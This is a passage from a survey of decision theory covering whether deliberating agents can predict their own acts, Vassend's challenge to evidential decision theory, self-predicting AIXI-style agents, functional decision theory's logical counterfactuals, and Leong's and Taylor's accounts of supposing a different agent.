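P(S | A) is usually defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A), so an agent who uses Jeffrey's formula seems to need a probability for her own act. Some philosophers deny that she can have one while she is still deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for this claim was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one, from a strong thesis, that she doesn't give them probabilities at all.

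Wolfgang Spohn's argument for the strong thesis assumes that the bets people accept reveal their probabilities. Someone who thinks rain is two-thirds likely should pay up to $10 for a bet that returns $15 if it rains, and up to $4 for one that returns $6. Suppose instead that the bets are on whether she goes out this evening, and that she would rather stay in unless going out earned her more than $4. She buys the first bet and goes out, because that earns her $5, but she declines the second, which would earn her only $2. The ratio of price to prize is the same in both bets, so no single ratio describes how she bets on going out. Spohn concludes that she has no probability for it.

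Rabinowicz replies that this works only if she is certain that she will go out once she has bought the bet. Otherwise she risks losing her $10. But to be certain of that, she would have to be certain that she will act rationally. She would then be certain about her choice, which even the weak thesis rules out. He also considers a repaired argument, that the bet can't measure how likely she was to go out before it was offered, because offering it makes her more likely to go out. He objects that this would equally rule out probabilities for what she will do next week.

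Levi's own argument concerns an agent who prefers option a to option b and can bet that she will do a. She controls both the bet and the act, so she loses nothing by paying $100 for a bet that returns $100 if she does a. If her bets reveal her probabilities, she must be certain that she will do a. But Levi thinks an act she is certain she won't perform isn't an option for her, so a is her only option and the rules of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

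Rabinowicz answers that being willing to buy the bet and do *a* is different from being willing to buy the bet. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she might not change lanes. Levi (2007) replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that if the agent controls both whether she buys the bet and whether she does *a*, she has no reason to doubt that she will do *a*. If she considers the bet by itself, she is predicting her behaviour as an observer would and is no longer deliberating about *a*.

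Levi adds that he considers a deliberating agent's probabilities for her own acts useless to her, but never claimed that having them was incoherent. Their uselessness would threaten EDT much less than their incoherence, because P(A) doesn't appear in Jeffrey's formula. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes Joyce making a similar point. He agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", but he sees no need to ban probabilities for acts as long as they don't enter the calculation of expected utility.

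Rabinowicz thinks that an agent could have the conditional probabilities without having P(A), provided that some complete set of probabilities would fit them. Jeffrey's original theory would need weakening to allow this. The agent's other evidence may also give her a probability for her act whether she wants one or not. Suppose that, besides the usual record, 99% of the people who found B full had taken only B, and 99% of those who found it empty had taken both. To apply all these figures to herself consistently, she must think she is 50% likely to take only B.

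Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects Levi's and Spohn's claim altogether and tries to rebut the main arguments for it. He points out that if the claim were true, everyone who deliberates would have gaps in their probabilities, and he thinks these gaps would cause trouble for the usual definition of conditional probability and for the standard rule for updating on evidence.

Some of the dispute may be verbal. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that Joyce in effect accepts the thesis, since he holds that a deliberating agent's beliefs about her own acts need not match her prior evidence about them. EDT needs neither the strong thesis nor its denial. Nonrealism, however, needs something like the weak thesis, because an agent who is certain what she will do has only one possibility left to consider.

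### When the best act changes nothing

Vassend presents a harder case for EDT that involves no predictors. A computer freezes about once every three weeks, so its owner thinks it is two-thirds likely to get through next week without freezing. She knows nothing about repairing computers. She reasons that leaving it alone won't affect how it runs and that trying to fix it would probably make it worse, so she leaves it alone. She doesn't need exact probabilities to decide this.

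Vassend argues that EDT can't represent her reasoning. In EDT, the natural way to say that leaving the computer alone has no effect is that the probability of a good week given that she leaves it alone equals her overall probability of a good week, two-thirds. Saying that tinkering makes things worse means that the probability given tinkering is lower than two-thirds. These two claims contradict each other. Her overall probability has to be an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to take each action, and an average of two-thirds and a smaller number is less than two-thirds.

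The proof assumes only that some set of probabilities for the owner's acts would fit her other beliefs, not that she has such probabilities. It has an exception when the probability of tinkering is zero, because the lower figure then has no weight in the average and both claims can be true. This exception won't help an owner who is still undecided.

In CDT, leaving something alone is the act that doesn't change the causal model. Suppose a device works when two parts are in the same position. The first part is equally likely to be up or down, and the second copies it 90% of the time. If nobody touches the device, it works 90% of the time. Forcing the second part into either position breaks its link with the first, so the parts match only half the time. Both of the owner's claims are true in CDT, which can compare the device before and after an intervention.

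A supporter of EDT could give up the first claim. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that she will tinker, and a one-third chance that the computer will have a good week if she does. Her overall probability of a good week is about 63%, and it rises to 67% if she learns that she will leave the computer alone. EDT still gives her the right advice, because a 67% chance of a good week is better than a 33% chance.

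Vassend objects that she can then no longer set her overall probability by the computer's past record, and that her beliefs about the computer depend on her beliefs about herself. These seem to be minor drawbacks. If the record comes from weeks when nobody tinkered with the computer, it is evidence of how the computer behaves when she leaves it alone. If there is a real chance that she will open it up next week, she should be a little less confident that it will work.

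It is harder to say where the one-third comes from. People often try to fix computers that have already started to fail, so amateur repairs would have a bad record even if they did no harm. To allow for this, the owner has to reason about causes. Vassend argues that if supporters of EDT can use any causal reasoning they like to set their conditional probabilities, they can match every verdict of CDT, and the difference between the theories almost disappears.

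### Agents that predict themselves

Some recent mathematical work describes agents that do assign probabilities to their own acts. It builds on AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. Like Alexei with his video game, AIXI is separate from its environment. A later version, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own acts.

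*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as part of the world. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behavior. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about other agents that resemble it.

They illustrate this with two copies of the same agent playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If an agent is 99% sure that its copy will make the same choice, cooperating has an expected payoff of $990,000 and defecting $11,000, the same as in Newcomb's problem.

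Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent assigns positive probability to the universe it is actually in. This is hard to achieve because that universe contains other agents that are trying to predict the agent.

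Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. They use it to construct agents that consider all computable universes and still have a grain of truth. They also prove that if such an agent favours simpler universes, it will always treat its own policy as giving some information about its environment. Roughly, this is because a universe full of similar agents has a shorter description than one full of different agents.

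None of this guarantees that the agents will cooperate. The equilibrium depends on what each agent believes, and experience mainly corrects an agent's beliefs about the acts it performs. An agent that always defects may never learn that if it cooperated, its copy would too.

Predicting one's own acts also doesn't require treating them as evidence about anyone else. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. But in the paper's main results, each player assumes that the others' strategies are independent. In repeated games with known rules, these players come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the only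 Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. A program can approximate the paper's strategies as closely as one likes, but it can never determine how close it has come.

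## Supposing that one's decision procedure gives a different output

EDT and CDT give different advice to someone who plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. Each must cooperate or defect, and the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's first:

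| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

A CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed, so defecting looks $1,000 better to her, just as taking both boxes does in Newcomb's problem. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because her own choice is good evidence of her twin's.

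FDT also recommends cooperating, but it relies on a counterfactual instead of on evidence. The agent asks how her current reasoning should end. If it ends in "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it ends in "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She ignores the two outcomes in which the twins choose differently, because she doesn't suppose that the same procedure could give different outputs for the same input.

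### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind this reasoning subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. For example, humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently might build calculators on opposite sides of the universe. Neither calculator influences the other, and they may have no relevant cause in common. But someone who sees one display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can expect the other to give the same answer.

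Subjunctive dependence includes causal dependence, but correlation alone is not enough. A scribe who copies down whatever a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if the display had been different. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. An FDT agent smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the cancer doesn't run or model her decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, she treats the contents of box B as depending on her choice because the predictor does model it.

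The formal version of FDT resembles that of CDT. Let V be the value of the outcome and x what the agent has observed. The two theories choose the act a that maximises these quantities:

- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here "do" marks an intervention, P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of dependencies, including logical ones. In the agent's model, the variable FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of her decision procedure on those inputs. She can refer to the output without knowing what it is, just as someone can refer to the millionth digit of pi without having calculated it.

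The formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent updates her beliefs on what she sees, whereas an FDT agent uses it to select which output to set. Suppose an FDT agent faces transparent boxes and sees that both are full. If she sets her output for that observation to "only B", there is a 99% chance that the predictor fills B and she gets $1,000,000. Otherwise B is empty and she takes both boxes for $1,000, so her average is $990,010. If she sets it to "both", there is a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, so her average is $11,000. She therefore takes only B and leaves the $1,000 behind. Both averages include cases where B is empty, even though she can see that it is full.

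### Which node to cut

Nothing in the method of intervening on a causal diagram tells an agent to intervene on the output of her procedure. Anna Salamon made this point in a 2009 forum post, *Decision theory*, which describes three nodes that could represent the agent's choice:

- **Her act.** The prediction doesn't depend on it, so she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
- **Her "innards".** This is the physical circuitry between her senses and her acts. The predictor scanned it, so different innards would have led to a different prediction, and she takes only B.
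- **The output of the abstract algorithm she is an instance of.** This fixes her act, accurate predictions of it, and the acts of anyone else who runs the algorithm. Again she takes only B.

The last two recommend different actions in a prisoner's dilemma where the other player can't scan the agent's brain. An agent who considers changing her innards defects, because the change would have no effect on the other player. An agent who considers setting the output of her algorithm cooperates if she thinks it likely enough that he runs the same one. Let r be the chance that he does, and suppose that otherwise his choice has no connection with hers. With the payoffs above, cooperating gains her $1,000,000r and costs her $1,000, so it is better whenever r is above 0.001.

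The same method gives a definite answer for each choice of node. Two people who choose different nodes can therefore agree on the method and every physical fact of the case, and still disagree about what would happen if the agent chose otherwise.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare these choices within a single kind of diagram. A mechanised graph gives every ordinary variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule to the act and another from the rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because an accurate predictor's guess depends on how the agent decides. The three main theories then maximise:

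- EDT: E(U | act, observation)
- CDT: E(U | do(act), observation)
- FDT: E(U | do(rule))

FDT differs from CDT in two separate ways. It is "updateless", meaning that the agent chooses a rule without conditioning on what she has observed, and it uses a logical notion of intervention instead of a physical one. In the twin case, suppose that the agent and her twin have identical source code, which compiles into a decision rule in each of them. A physical intervention changes the result of compiling the code in the agent but not in her twin. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin's rule changes too.

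Separating the two differences yields six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | only B | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | only B | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | only B | only B | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | only B | only B | defect |
| FDT | only B | only B | cooperate |

Updateless CDT agrees with FDT about both box problems, and it relies only on the physical influence of the agent's rule on the prediction. One can therefore get much of FDT's best-known advice by supposing that the agent had a different rule when the predictor examined her. This comes close to imagining a different agent, and it doesn't require supposing that a computation gives an output it doesn't give. Of these three problems, the two theories disagree only about the twin prisoner's dilemma.

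The diagrams also show that one version of the transparent-box problem is inconsistent. Suppose the predictor fills B if and only if she expects the agent to take only B, whatever the agent sees, and the agent's rule is to take only B exactly when it is empty. The agent then takes both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty, so the prediction is wrong either way and no predictor could be accurate about this agent. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule instead of the act. The predictor asks what the agent would do on seeing B full, answers "take both", and leaves B empty. The agent then takes only B and gets nothing, which is foolish but doesn't contradict the prediction.

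### How an agent could learn what depends on her output

To apply EDT, one can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they do and get. For CDT, MacDermott and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which an experimenter assigns acts in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. The same method works for updateless CDT if the experimenter assigns decision rules instead of acts.

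MacDermott and colleagues know of no corresponding procedure for FDT. An experimenter can rewrite the code in one copy of a program, but that physically changes only that copy. She can't make the same code, on the same input, give a different output wherever it runs, and then see what else is different. They conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem" because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how its followers could find out what they need to know. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Their formula takes the graph G as an input, and they don't know how to construct G from observation or experiment.

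MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only observed correlations between rules and results, and as far as they can tell, it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly specified, such as the smoking lesion. If they are right, an agent could follow nearly all of FDT's advice without using logical counterfactuals.

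### Impossible suppositions

Even with unlimited data, there may be no correct answer about what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different output. Such a procedure gives its output by logical necessity, so an agent following FDT has to reason about what would follow from something impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

On the closest-world theory, every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) is true, because no possible world makes its antecedent true and its consequent false. What a procedure outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the agent's procedure in fact outputs "only B", there is no possible world where it outputs "both". The theory therefore implies both that B would have been empty had the procedure output "both" and that B would have been full, so it can't help anyone choose.

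Many philosophers think the standard theory is wrong about such cases. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that we would have been surprised if Hobbes had succeeded, and false that his success would have cured sick children in Afghanistan. Vacuism is the view that both claims are true, simply because the supposition is impossible. Timothy Williamson defends it partly because it preserves a strong logic. Its opponents say that some counterpossibles are false, and that vacuism gives no way to distinguish a serious hypothesis from an absurd one.

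One way to make some counterfactuals with impossible suppositions false is to add impossible worlds, where things that could not be true are true. Daniel Nolan, who brought impossible worlds into this debate, also proposed that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Ordinary counterfactuals then work as before, and impossible worlds matter only when the supposition is impossible.

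This creates a new difficulty, because very few inferences are valid in a world that can break any law of logic. An agent might suppose that her procedure outputs "both" and that the predictor's model has the same output as her procedure, but still be unable to conclude that the model outputs "both".

Huang and Wen try to preserve more reasoning by dividing the impossible worlds into layers. In some, classical logic holds but some other necessary truth fails, for example because gold has atomic number 50 instead of 79. In others, logic fails, and a statement and its negation can both be true. If a supposition is logically possible, their selection function may pick out only worlds where classical logic holds, so one can still reason normally about what gold with 50 protons would be like. An extension also requires the function to pick out at least one world, so that an impossible supposition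 never makes everything true by default.

Huang and Wen don't discuss decision theory, but FDT's supposition seems to belong in the layer with the strange gold. "This procedure outputs 'both'" contradicts itself only when combined with the axioms of arithmetic and the details of the code. An agent could therefore suppose it and keep classical logic, as long as she gives up one of those axioms or details. The logic doesn't determine which one she should give up, and it allows her to select worlds where B is full or worlds where B is empty. So the logic makes the supposition consistent, but doesn't by itself make the counterfactual well defined.

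### The reply that only a few such questions matter

Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT doesn't need a complete theory of counterpossibles, because its followers need to answer only a narrow class of questions, such as how a particular predictor's prediction would change if the FDT procedure had a different output. They add that people already do something similar. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when others are predicting them and think about what their choices imply for those predictions.

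The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent who doesn't yet know what her procedure will output. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem will be almost certain that her procedure outputs "only B", and she must still imagine that it outputs "both". She is more like a mathematician asking what would be true if a proven theorem were false.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers how mathematicians reason from suppositions they want to refute. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is, multiply all the primes together and add 1, which would give a prime larger than the largest prime. They accept every step, including the contradiction. If "what would be the case" means "whatever one can derive", then anything would be the case if FDT gave a different output, including that box B contained a round square. Huang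 and Wen cite proofs by contradiction for the opposite purpose, arguing that vacuism has difficulty accommodating them.

Proofs by contradiction probably don't settle the matter. A mathematician who wants a contradiction can follow every consequence of her supposition, but an FDT agent has to stop before reaching one. The agent needs a rule for where to stop, and FDT doesn't supply it.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs remain coherent. The rules of probability require her to be certain of anything that follows logically from what she is certain of. She breaks that rule if she stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing that her procedure gives an output it doesn't give, because arithmetic entails that the supposition is false. The graph in FDT's formula avoids an explicit contradiction by treating the output as an ordinary variable, which the agent can set without checking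 whether the value is consistent with arithmetic. The counterfactual has a definite answer given the graph, but the formula doesn't include a way to tell whether the graph is correct.

Another defence is that CDT has the same problem. If the world is deterministic, a physical agent can perform only one act, so a CDT agent also imagines something that can't happen. The forum post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers that CDT doesn't require the agent to hold the initial state of the universe fixed, so she never has to suppose that this state determines one act while she performs another. The difference is real, because the universe could have started differently, but 6288 + 1048 could not have equalled anything but 7336.

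### How far the change spreads

If the agent can reason about a different output, she must still decide what else changes with it. Schwarz asks whether she may hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If not, she could choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

The same issue arises when other people follow FDT. In one of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and nothing he does could change that.

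William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is often no fact about which systems run the same procedure. He compares a calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever the first would not, and vice versa. The two compute different functions if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same function in different notation if its meaning is reversed abroad. MacAskill thinks that which algorithm a physical process runs depends only on how people interpret its inputs and outputs. On many accounts of computation, a process runs a great number of algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure, and supposing that the procedure gives a different output would then mean supposing that the economy is different too.

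This objection is strongest against a theory that needs an exact answer about what every physical system computes. Nobody seriously doubts that two copies of one program, running on the same kind of computer, compute the same thing. It is much harder to say whether a human predictor who has formed an impression of someone's character computes the same thing as that person. Newcomb's problem does not include enough detail about the predictor to tell which of these cases applies.

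MacAskill also gives a case where the counterfactual is fairly clear but acting on it seems disastrous. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb and has a note saying that the predictor expected her to take Right.

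FDT tells her to take Left, because if her procedure output "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Before the prediction, being someone who takes Left is worthwhile, since it saves $100 at a negligible risk. MacAskill replies that she now knows what each box contains, and he thinks any plausible theory should tell her to take the better one.

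### When the predictor simulates the agent

Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's procedure. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Another paints the transparent box green because she knows green is the agent's favourite colour. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. He thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. FDT's recommendation would also have to switch at some point as a crude predictor gradually became more sophisticated, and he finds it implausible that a tiny change in the predictor could change what the agent should do. He says FDT remains a "promissory note" until someone explains its counterfactuals.

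Writing in August 2026, Neal accepts that the right choice depends on how the prediction is made, so he recommends taking both boxes if the predictor uses statistics and only B if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. He argues that a statistical predictor using today's technology could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. His advice about simulation rests on a functionalist view of consciousness, on which having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On that view the simulation would be conscious too, and a participant could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation.

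A short calculation shows why CDT could then favour taking only B. Let q be the agent's probability that she is the simulation, and suppose that the simulation's choice fixes the prediction and that she wants the real participant to be rich in either case. If she is the simulation, choosing only B causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If she is the real participant, it costs her $1,000. Taking only B is better when

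$1,000,000q > $1,000(1 − q)

which is true when q is greater than about 0.001. Neal adds that if simulations are somewhat unreliable, and the predictor therefore runs several, the participant may do best by choosing at random.

On MacAskill's reading of FDT, Neal's version of CDT gives the same advice as FDT for both kinds of predictor. It needs no impossible supposition, because the simulated agent's decision physically causes what goes into the box. But it depends on functionalism and on the claim that near-perfect prediction requires simulation. If a predictor could prove what a program will do by analysing its code, there might be no simulated agent for the participant to mistake herself for, but an FDT agent would still take only B.

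In the twin prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent can't influence the other prisoner's choice even if she doesn't know which of the two she is, so under CDT she should defect whichever she is. Neal also concludes that defecting is right in the prisoner's dilemma, given the usual assumptions about what the players want.

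## Supposing that one is a different agent

An FDT agent who takes only B has to imagine that the same procedure, on the same input, had output "both". She could avoid this impossible supposition by imagining that someone with a slightly different procedure had stood in her place. Such a person could have existed, and the predictor would have examined that person and made its prediction accordingly.

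Chris Leong recommends this approach in the forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019). He calls the counterfactuals of CDT "decision counterfactuals". They change the act but nothing before it. If someone in fact defects in a prisoner's dilemma, the decision counterfactual describes a person who is a defector until the moment of choice and then cooperates. Leong considers this inconsistent, because nothing in her past accounts for the act. A "raw counterfactual" also changes the model of what came before the act, so that the whole story is consistent. Here it would describe a person with a different character, who cooperates because of it.

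Leong thinks decision counterfactuals are useful because they usually approximate raw ones with much less work. Nobody has the data to trace an ordinary choice back through a person's life and change what led to it. Sjölander's equations for the smoking lesion show why the approximation works in that case. If a non-smoker's error term for smoking, ε_A, had been different, perhaps because she was less stubborn about refusing cigarettes, she would smoke and every equation would still hold. Since ε_A appears only in the equation for smoking, her lesion status and cancer outcome would be the same as if an intervention had made her smoke. The two counterfactuals therefore give the same utility, even though they describe different people.

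The shortcut fails when making the past consistent would require changing a part of the environment that matters. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examined the agent before she chose, so changing the agent early enough to explain a different choice also changes what the predictor saw, and therefore what is in B. Leong concludes that we should use raw counterfactuals here, and under these, agents who take only B do better.

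Leong's argument works best for a perfect predictor. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, we can also consistently imagine that the agent takes only B and finds it empty, because the agent is one of the few people the predictor gets wrong. A defender of CDT could say that we should imagine this case, since it changes less about the actual situation. Leong needs some further reason to imagine a typical person who takes only B instead.

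Which raw counterfactuals are available also depends on what the agent knows. In an earlier post, *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, Leong describes two players who each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The first player will choose A. If the second player hears that their choices will match, she can imagine choosing B only by imagining that both of them choose B. If she hears instead that the first player will choose A, she must imagine that only she chooses B. The physical situation is the same apart from what she hears. If she hears both facts, A is the only choice consistent with what she knows.

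### Seeing the full box

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor seems to put the agent in the same position. The predictor puts the million in B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only B on seeing it full. The agent sees the million, so the predictor must have expected her to take only B. Since the predictor is never wrong, she will take only B. The question of what she should do then has a trivial answer, because only one act is consistent with what she sees.

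To get a real decision problem, Leong erases some of this information. He first forgets which boxes the agent will take. Anyone who knows the rules could work that out from the full box, so he also has to forget that B is full. Finally, he stops asking only about an agent who sees a million and asks how well each agent does in the end, whatever she sees. The rules and the perfect predictor remain, along with every agent who could have walked in. For this purpose an agent is just a policy, and there are four:

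| If B is full, she takes | If B is empty, she takes | She finds B | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| only B | only B | full | $1,000,000 |
| only B | both | full | $1,000,000 |
| both | both | empty | $1,000 |
| both | only B | empty | $0 |

Agents who would take only box B when it is full get the million, so Leong recommends being one of them. He says the reward depends only on whether the agent ends up taking one box or two, but the agent in the last row takes one box and gets nothing. She is the agent whose choice no predictor could foresee in the version that MacDermott and colleagues found inconsistent. It is safer to say the reward depends on how the agent would respond to a full box, which Leong allowed for in a later post.

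A defender of CDT will object that this changes the question. The agent wanted to know what to do now that she can see the million, but the table compares people who have not looked yet.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied to Leong's post. He agrees that the agent should take only B, but he doesn't think she has to forget anything first. Suppose a perfect predictor will cook you one of the dinners she predicts you would eat. She may serve a pudding you dislike if you would eat it, but never if you would refuse it. You should therefore be someone who refuses, even though anyone who is served the pudding can infer that they are going to eat it. Demski concludes that it makes sense to ask what an agent would do in a situation that her own answer rules out.

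### Predicting what someone would do in a situation she never meets

In the last two rows of the table, the predictor leaves B empty because the agent would take both boxes if it saw that B was full. But with a perfect predictor, no such agent ever sees B full, so it isn't obvious what the prediction is about.

Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* illustrates this difficulty with a problem called Parfit's Hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $50 when they arrive. Being left behind is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. If the driver predicts perfectly, a man who never pays never reaches town. Asking what such a man would do in town therefore assumes a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

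One could give the driver a small chance of error. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. A man who never pays will then sometimes reach town. Even if she draws another number, we can ask what he would have done if she had drawn 1. Leong doesn't think this solves the original problem, because an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one.

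His own solution is to distinguish a situation from an input that represents it. Let o be the observations a traveller would make if he started in the desert and ended up in town. A fixed function f turns o into a label for that situation, and the traveller's decision procedure d turns labels into acts. A perfect driver predicts

d(f(o))

The procedure of the man who never pays has the output "don't pay" for the input o, even though he never receives o, just as a program has an output for a file that nobody will ever give it. The driver leaves him in the desert and he loses the equivalent of $1,000,000, whereas a man who always pays loses $50. Similarly, the predictor with the transparent boxes can consider how an agent's procedure responds to the input "B is full", even if the agent will never see a full box.

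Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory already used something very similar. Demski thinks the word "input" is too narrow, because an agent may learn what she will do from her own reasoning rather than from observation.

If the predictor works by simulation, the agent may not need to forget anything. An agent who sees a full box could be the simulation, and she can take both boxes without contradicting the rules because the predictor then leaves the real box empty. Leong answers that a predictor might work out the agent's choice by high-level reasoning, without a complete simulation. Neal would deny this for human agents, because he thinks only a simulation of their thoughts could predict them almost perfectly. Leong later decided that "erasure" was a misleading name for his method. He preferred to loosen the assumption that the agent sees a full box, so that she either sees one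 or is a simulation that the predictor has shown one.

### Deciding what to forget

Erasure also gives Emmy a way to choose between the $5 bill and the $10 bill. She knew herself so well that taking the $5 contradicted what she knew. Leong suggests that she forget everything about herself except that she takes the $5 with some probability p. Her expected payoff is then

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

This is highest when p is 0, so she should take the $10. She doesn't need to know that she is the kind of agent who always takes the larger amount.

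Forgetting that an agent prefers more money causes trouble if she has more choices to make later. Suppose that after taking only B from the transparent boxes, she can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, but after taking both, she can choose between nothing and $10,000,000. Taking only B might then bring her $1,001,000 or $1,002,000, and taking both might bring her $1,000 or $10,001,000, so neither act has a single payoff. Leong solves this by evaluating one policy that covers all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then choose the $10,000,000.

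Leong first suggests that the method works when the way an agent decides matters only through what she does or what others predict she will do. That excludes a problem that rewards agents who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet and punishes all others, because someone who has forgotten how she makes decisions has forgotten what the reward depends on. But Leong thinks some problems that break this condition are still fair. One example is a problem where the reward depends on which option a program picks and on whether it runs for a short or a long time. He calls this fair in a limited sense, as long as someone could write a program that works out the best combination and achieves it.

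Demski mainly objects that the method leaves so much open that it hardly simplifies the original problem. A decision theorist can look at the transparent boxes from outside and see that the agent should forget the full box. The agent cannot see herself from outside, and she needs a rule that she can apply from inside the problem. Leong admits that he has no general rule. He would be pleased even with a method that people had to apply by hand, because it would show which assumptions their intuitions rely on.

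This is a reasonable aim, but it makes the method hard to test. In each of these examples, the person describing the problem decides what the agent should forget and already has a good idea of which answer is sensible.

### Finding different source code

In 2020 Jessica Taylor proposed a related account for agents that have read their own code. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A, believes that it could do either X or Y, and does X. It later runs A on the observations it had made and finds that A outputs X. If its code was A, it could have done Y only if A had output Y on those observations, which is impossible.

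Taylor thinks the robot's mistake is to assume that it would still have found code A if it had done Y. Doing Y would have meant having a different policy, and one program can't implement two policies. So its code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would have found B when it looked. Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code. The imagined world contains no impossible computation, but it has a different past, in which someone wrote B instead of A.

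Most models of decision-making assume that what an agent has observed so far depends only on what it has already done. Taylor's account has to give up this assumption. The robot reads its code before it acts, but on this account, what it reads depends on its whole policy, including how it would act after reading.

This makes policies harder to evaluate. Suppose the robot considers the policy "on reading A, do Y". A robot with that policy doesn't have code A, so it never reads A. It reads some other code, such as B, and does what its policy prescribes for B. So the instruction about A isn't enough for the robot to work out what would happen.

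### The likeliest world with such an agent

Demski objected that a consistent world may still be the wrong one to use. Suppose a robot has often chosen between going left, which always paid $10, and going right, which always paid $5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a robot that would go right despite the same experience. The most likely world containing such a robot might be very different from the real one, for example a world where these choices are rare and going right would probably pay $100. The real robot would then go right and get $5 instead of $10.

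Going right can look better to the robot even if it thinks $100 is unlikely. If it gives $100 a probability of 10% and $5 a probability of 90%, going right has an expected payoff of $14.50, compared with $10 for going left. Like the clever professor with his tyres, the robot infers that if it went right, there must have been something good there.

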